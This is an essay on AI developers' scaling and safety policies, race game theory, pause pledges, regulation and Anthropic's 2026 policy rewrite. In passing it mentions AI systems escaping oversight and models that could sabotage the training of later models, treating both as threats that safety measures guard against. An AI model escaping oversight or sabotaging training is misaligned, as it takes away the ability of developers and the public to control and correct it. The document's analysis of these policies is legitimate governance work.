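In 2023 Anthropic refused to judge its models by comparing them with other companies' models. It said that doing so could start a "race to the bottom", and that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

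The October 2024 version added a much broader exception in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out, and version 2.2 kept it. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case. If it lowered them, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

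OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has no separate exception, but when it assesses the risk of releasing a model, it can consider whether similar models are already available with weaker protection. It doesn't promise to tell the public when this changes its decision.

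The reasoning behind these clauses is partly convincing for misuse but much weaker for loss of control. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking it in Claude protects few people. But this assumes that the two models are equally useful and equally easy to obtain, and a company eager to release its own model may be too quick to believe that. With loss of control, a second AI system that escapes oversight adds to the danger, whatever the first one does.

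If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival limits this, but a company could comply by being only slightly safer than a very careless competitor. Anthropic's footnote had made its pause commitment conditional even before the company withdrew it in February 2026, though Williams and Freund note that many people had understood the commitment as binding.

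### From promise to legal duty

Until 2025 no law specifically required companies to follow their own policies. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

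A developer may still change its policy, but it must publish any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state has some information about work that is otherwise hidden.

SB 53 leaves the most important choices to developers. They have to explain how they set and assess their thresholds, but the law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or require a pause when a model reaches one. As with the Illinois audits, a developer with a lax policy can comply easily, and the legal duty gives developers one more reason to keep their promises vague.

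The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement for these models is due to begin in August 2026.

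Signatories must write a safety framework, carry it out and report to the EU's AI Office on each model. The code goes further than SB 53 on whether a company may proceed with a model, because a signatory must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and may proceed only if the model meets that standard. This comes close to making the central promise of an if-then commitment enforceable. But the company still proposes the standard and makes the first judgement, so much depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to challenge the company.

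Companies helped shape these rules by adopting their own policies first. Anthropic had hoped its policy would inform legislation, and it counts SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code as successes. The laws did not prevent companies from changing their policies, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that covers the "relevant parts" of its approach. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separate documents make it easier for a regulator to see what a company is legally required to do. They may also mean that the strongest promises, such as halting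 development at a Critical threshold, remain voluntary.

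## The argument over stopping alone, up to the end of 2025

The exceptions in these policies rest on an argument Google's Pichai made in 2023, that one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals continue. Whether he was right depends on how rivals would react, and on whether the danger comes from every powerful model or only from the first. Researchers began studying the problem mathematically ten years before the first safety policy.

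### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

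Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If every team has chosen the same safety level s and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra risk in that case reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

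The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

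The last column also shows how much caution a lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in skill and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, which would make winning worth less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can take 30% of full precautions. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, applies much the same idea to a real company. In Plan C, the leading developer uses a lead of two to nine months to work on keeping its AI under control.

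The model leaves out a lot that matters for a pause. No team can drop out, since even a team that takes every safety precaution is still trying to build the AI. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to a rival who slows down. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and waiting never makes safety easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues explain quite well why competitors cut corners, but their model can't predict what would happen if a company publicly stopped.

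### What newer models add

Economists took up that question in several papers in 2025 and 2026. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter the race.

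But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

The outcome depends heavily on whether rivals can see the restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop for good. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is relatively high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point, because the first to stop knows the other will notice and follow. If firms find out slowly, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. If they find out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

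Fudenberg and Koh also allow for the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

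This is consistent with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the two cases involve different information. A leader hurries when it knows that a rival is close behind, but has a reason to stop if it knows that the rival has stopped. A company could in principle reveal that it has paused a training run without revealing how good its models are.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of one company's restraint. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own share of that loss. Each also wants to move quickly, because a year's head start multiplies its odds of winning the market by 2.5. When all three race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research, and the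 chance of catastrophe is 75%.

If one lab cuts that research to almost nothing, its rivals slow down a bit, reducing the share of their computing they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three labs to the same low level, the risk is 6%. One lab acting alone therefore lowers the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of those 18 points come from removing the danger of the lab's own models, since the risk would still fall to about 61% if its rivals did not slow down at all.

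These percentages are only as reliable as their inputs. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The common rule would also bring research close to a halt, stretching an 18-month period of development to 69 months. If the rule could delay development by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%. In this model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what they would keep anyway. If it is smaller, they speed up.

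### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the leading company has an 80% chance of finishing first, and its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its only rival's system has a 15% chance of causing one. If only the first system finished matters, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15%, or 11%.

If the leader pauses to do safety work, its own risk falls to 8%, but its chance of finishing first also falls, to 50%.

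| | Leader's risk | Leader's chance of being first | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Pause, rival unchanged | 8% | 50% | 15% | 11.5% |
| Pause, rival slightly more careful | 8% | 50% | 14% | 11% |
| Pause, rival much more careful | 8% | 50% | 12% | 10% |

If the rival doesn't change, the pause makes the world slightly less safe, because losing the lead adds 1.5 percentage points of risk and the leader's better safety removes only 1. But the pause makes the world safer if it also lowers the rival's risk by more than one point, perhaps because the rival feels less hurried or uses the leader's safety research. Overall risk stays the same if the rival's risk falls to 14%, since 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 14% = 11%.

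A shorter pause might also work. If the rival's risk stayed at 15%, the total risk would stay the same if the leader kept a 57% chance of finishing first. With a more reckless rival, whose risk was 30%, the longer pause would raise the total risk from 14% to 19%, and the rival would have to cut its own risk to 20% to offset the increase.

This assumes that whoever comes second can do no harm. If both systems get built and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the pause lowers the total risk from 23.5% to 21.8%, even if the rival changes nothing. Gan's model resembles this version, which is why one lab's restraint helps there. People who expect the first powerful AI to determine the outcome have much more reason to worry about losing the lead than people who think each new system adds to the danger.

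### The case for stopping alone

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, argued before the 2023 letters, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), that many people had assumed they were in an arms race. She compares several simple games. In the arms race, each side can build or pass. Building uses up one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten, so building is always the better choice. In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so a sensible player never builds, whatever the other does.

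Grace then considers a mixture, in which there is a 50% chance that both sides lose ten if either side builds at all. The table gives one player's average result.

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player passes | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Here it's best to do whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of doom is below 45%, copy the rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. Grace warns that the payoffs are made up, and that extinction is obviously worse than losing ten times the cost of building. A worse payoff for extinction would lower the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because once the rival builds, the player faces the same chance of extinction whether or not it builds too. The game still shows that "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to build only when the risk is within a certain range.

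Grace also gives an example in which slowing down is best even though the rival is racing at full speed and doing no safety work. An uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. If the player puts everything into safety, its chance of being first falls from 50% to zero, but half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, which outweighs the lost chance of winning. The result depends heavily on how much of the benefit reaches the rival, so a company that publishes its research, and whose rivals use it, is in a much better position to stop than one whose work nobody else adopts.

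A pause can also signal that a company means what it says about the danger, because it gives up revenue, which signing a statement doesn't require. This might persuade a rival or a government that the danger is real, but only if outsiders can see what the company is giving up. When Murati said in 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was giving up anything. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The episode looks like a clear case of a rival taking the place of a company that waits, but it is a poor test of restraint as a signal because Anthropic made no public promise that others could match.

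Restraint might also put pressure on others less deliberately, through social disapproval. Grace points out that people often avoid doing something because those around them would disapprove, even without a treaty. Without explicitly coordinating, many countries have held back from cloning humans or altering their genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. If AI researchers came to see certain work as shameful, companies would find it harder to hire people to do it. One company stopping could help create that stigma, but companies stand to make far more money from AI than anyone has from cloning people.

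The remaining argument applies whatever rivals do. Grace writes that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, agrees that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could be the cause.

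In the worked example, the leader's own system accounts for 8 of the 11 points of risk. If the leader pauses, its system accounts for only 4 points, but the total rises to 11.5. Someone who thinks the main duty is to avoid causing a catastrophe oneself still has a reason to pause, but someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens does not.

### The case against

Carlsmith wrote his essay in November 2025 to explain why he was joining Anthropic, and he does not think the company should shut down on its own. He would prefer that nobody be allowed to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists understand much better how to do it safely. He thinks that without such a rule, the only good reason to try to build it is that someone else otherwise will, though he adds that this reason is easy to abuse.

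Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic earlier that year, argued more bluntly against stopping alone in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He rejected the idea that all the companies secretly wish they could slow down. He thought some don't believe in the risks and others may not mind them. He said these companies would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

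Karnofsky has a large financial interest in this being true, since his wife co-founded Anthropic. But his argument identifies an assumption in many of the economic models, which is that a rival responds to restraint because it also fears the catastrophe. A company that doesn't believe in the danger behaves like Fudenberg and Koh's "crazy type", even if it is acting rationally given its beliefs. Carlsmith makes the same point about the idea that a company should act as it wants everyone to act. He argues that some competitors plan to press ahead regardless, so setting them an example is unlikely to work.

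Karnofsky concedes that stopping would slow AI progress a little, because fewer people would be working on it, and he would welcome that in itself. He still opposes stopping because he thinks the losses would outweigh this benefit.

A company that stops alone mostly loses influence. At the frontier, it can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, show regulators what is practical, and study dangerous behaviour in the most powerful models. It can also use its responsible practices to attract recruits, which pushes competitors to improve. Revenue from current models pays for all of this. If the company stops, it may lose the money, the staff and eventually the attention of governments.

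Karnofsky draws on his experience funding campaigns for farm animals. Protesters persuaded one food company after another to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he estimates that about half of the promises, perhaps more, were kept. He thinks the campaigns worked because the change was cheap. The comparison supports his view that companies will copy inexpensive safety measures, but it also suggests that few would copy a pause.

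An obvious weakness of the argument from influence is that it can justify staying in the race forever. A company has to use its influence at some point, and the most valuable uses may be the ones that hurt its business most. Carlsmith says he is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing good things that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy or publishing safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Neither he nor Karnofsky names a test result or a level of risk that would show the time had come. Semafor reported that Anthropic itself used the argument about rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

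### The argument about China

Many people who would accept a slower pace among American companies object to letting China lead. Grace describes their worry in TIME that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may shape the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful", a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disputes. Dario Amodei still held a version of this view in November 2026, when he wrote that stopping was neither feasible nor desirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

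This argument is much stronger against a pause by the whole United States than against a pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would remain, and the country's lead over China would shrink only if Anthropic had been ahead of them or had been speeding up their progress. A company that cites China as its reason for not stopping alone is often really worried about its American competitors.

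At the national level, the argument has two parts. The first is that China would be less careful, so the risk of losing control would be higher. The second is that a Chinese success would be bad even if the AI were perfectly safe, because an authoritarian government would control it. Armstrong and colleagues call the second belief enmity. It may be justified, but it makes people accept more danger to win.

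Grace replies that racing is futile if the winner can't control what it builds, and that China's leaders don't want to die either. She adds that if the United States would gladly slow down if not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good for a country even on selfish grounds. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory study for the RAND Corporation, Root (2026) finds that shared dangers could create conditions for rival states to cooperate.

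Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary anyway. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

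The main difficulty with this plan is that an early pause uses up lead time the country may need later. If the talks fail, it will have less room to slow down when its models are more dangerous and safety researchers could learn more from studying them. Greenblatt's Plan C saves the lead for that later stage, but the country could lose it in the meantime, for example if a spy steals the model weights. Which plan is better depends mostly on whether an early pause would change Chinese leaders' minds, and there is very little evidence about that.

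### Promises to stop if others stop

A conditional pause pledge seems to avoid most of these objections, because the company gives up nothing as long as its competitors carry on. In Grace's mixed game, such a pledge is the right policy for the middle range of risk.

Protesters took up the idea in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices and demanded an immediate halt to frontier development, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. He had co-founded Stop AI after a split from Pause AI, a group that rejects breaking the law (Fortune, 2026). In London, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind with a narrower demand. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies in the West and China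 did the same, Dazed reported.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both answers at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. The answers are some evidence against Karnofsky's picture, since the heads of two leading companies said they would rather slow down together. But neither man pledged to pause, and Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate it.

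In March 2026 dozens of people marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that the chief executives commit to a conditional pause. Trazzi, one of the organisers, thought a pause could be enforced once everybody had agreed to it (Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Later that year Trazzi announced that his group had asked San Francisco's authorities to impose a pause in the city, so the group was no longer relying only on the companies.

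The condition weakens such a pledge. If it covers every major developer in the world, a single refusal releases everyone, so a company can sign knowing that it will probably never have to stop. A pledge that covers only three or four companies is more likely to take effect but leaves the others free to catch up. The signers would also have to agree on what counts as stopping and let someone check. Still, a company gives up almost nothing by making the pledge, and it would help rivals learn whether the company wants to stop or never will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that knowledge can determine whether companies stop or disaster follows, provided the rivals believe the pledge.

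### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed arrangement in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the capability, take precautions, and resume only when they had met agreed safety thresholds.

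This differs from a general pause because a particular discovery triggers it. It resembles an if-then commitment, except that one company's test result would bind the others too. The company that finds the danger would therefore lose less by stopping, but the others would have a reason to doubt the finding. The leading company could also be reluctant to look for dangers in its models if finding one helped only its competitors.

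Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. The third adds a single auditor who tests several companies' models, and in the fourth the law requires testing and pausing. They consider the idea promising but name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

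In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that stops entirely on its own makes no agreement, so it has little to fear from the Act. The risk begins when rivals agree to hold back a product. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", by examining how the agreement affects competition in practice.

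Safety concerns do not automatically justify an agreement between companies to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The engineers argued that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that they could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Companies that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument. They would do better to show that the pause was part of setting a safety standard.

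Antitrust law leaves some room for this. Gan notes that Department of Justice guidance applies the rule of reason to research ventures and standard-setting that qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Gan would distinguish rules about safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. The distinction may be hard to draw, because a company that slows its research also delays its next product. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even regular meetings to set safety standards, which six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026, may raise antitrust concerns.

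The four consumers' lawsuit over the companies' talk of slowing down may clarify some of this. Until a court rules or Congress acts, the coordinated pauses that depend most on private agreement carry the most legal risk. If lawmakers required a pause, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a law, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser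 to Donald Trump.

The prohibition had no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter. It targeted only the most extreme systems, so a company could comply and still sell and improve its existing products. No company would have to stop alone, because the prohibition would apply to everyone. But the proposal did not specify how governments would enforce a ban across borders, or how anyone would know before training a model that it would be superintelligent.

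The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, although all three had signed the one-sentence warning of 2023. Signing this statement would not have committed their companies to stop before their competitors did, so their absence suggests that fear of being overtaken was not their only reason for continuing. They may have thought a ban could not be enforced, or expected to make the technology safe before scientists in general agreed that it was.

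## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the policy's central promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company has adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the safeguards that might have forced a pause are now only recommendations.

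| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | On the recommendations to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Rivals | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival is careless | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful |
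| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| What follows at that threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards safety goals that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

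Anthropic kept every safeguard it was already using, so the change affects only future ones. Williams and Freund point out that the company's default used to be strong safeguards, which it could relax if a competitor was careless. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen only if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 has four capability thresholds, with two sets of measures for each.

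| What the model can do | What Anthropic will do regardless of others | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
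| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Do the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Research better security, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither powerful states, nor the company's own insiders, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

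Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. The gap between what it recommends and what it expects to do is widest for automated research, where it says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

The "strong argument" replaces the lists of safeguards that defined the old safety levels. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for models that nobody had built yet. That is reasonable, but it is easier to show that a company has not installed a particular safeguard than that its argument is not strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to decide.

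The clearest loss is in security, where protecting model weights from theft by states had been a future requirement and is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explanation.

### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. In October it completed a harder goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders it pays to attack its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is a good start, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results, and it doesn't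 have to stop training if it misses a goal.

Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, including those doing large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic must estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway. Anthropic must then compare itself with its rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Version 3.0 therefore allows Anthropic to proceed with a model it considers dangerous, as long as it admits this and the board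 and the Trust agree.

Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive a nearly complete report and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they cannot stop a model.

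### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still makes a narrow promise to delay, in an appendix. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and also has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

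Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, and its own safeguards were worse than theirs. If only one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

This is a conditional pledge to pause, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

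### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives for withdrawing the promise is that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for others to take precautions. Politicians in Washington had meanwhile shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic might also eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The announcement cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

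Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried about how the old requirements affected Anthropic's own work. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, which he thought would be a mistake for Anthropic. He thought staff were planning for a standard they couldn't reach instead of doing the most useful work they could finish, and that they had an incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. By contrast, he thought the level 3 requirement for protection against jailbreaks had worked because it was difficult but achievable.

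The complaint about governments fits the US better than the EU, whose code of practice already makes acceptable risk a condition for going ahead. The argument about distorted judgement is stronger, but Anthropic could also have addressed that problem by keeping the promise and letting an outsider judge whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such a review, which is a fair objection to relying on outside review immediately.

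Anthropic also considered defining the next safety level so loosely that it could easily comply. It decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy and chose to admit the problem openly.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some people who had understood the old policy as binding had heard this from Anthropic's staff. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to keep him from following the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions relying on the promise.

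Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and that METR's original proposal had suggested exceptions for a race against careless rivals. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions with the board's approval, so the change did not violate its terms. No model had triggered a pause either. But "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is more than a description of current plans. Readers could expect Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but they had much less reason to expect it to drop its promise to pause if it failed to meet them.

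The change also makes similar promises less credible. Outsiders need a promise to pause mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to be in that situation. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. One critic warned that if no company had to show that its models were safe, this would come to seem normal. The industry had not quite reached that point, since OpenAI still promised to halt at its Critical level.

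Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it paused. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate the danger its own models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

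They still think something was lost, because a report admitting unacceptable risk is unlikely to provoke the reaction a pause would have. They think Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing the most capable models. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for it.

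Their preference depends partly on whether the harm from falling behind would outweigh the value of a pause as a warning. Karnofsky expected that a pause in 2026 would make Anthropic look deluded. He also thought a company winning a race could more credibly propose a draw. One critic replied that a developer's caution is not permanent, and that a careful company stops being careful if it matches the speed of a careless one.

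Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause. He said he had written a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but outsiders can't hold the company to conditions they haven't seen.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems right, since the company was already free to pause and the new wording doesn't promise that it will.

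The same version redefines the threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

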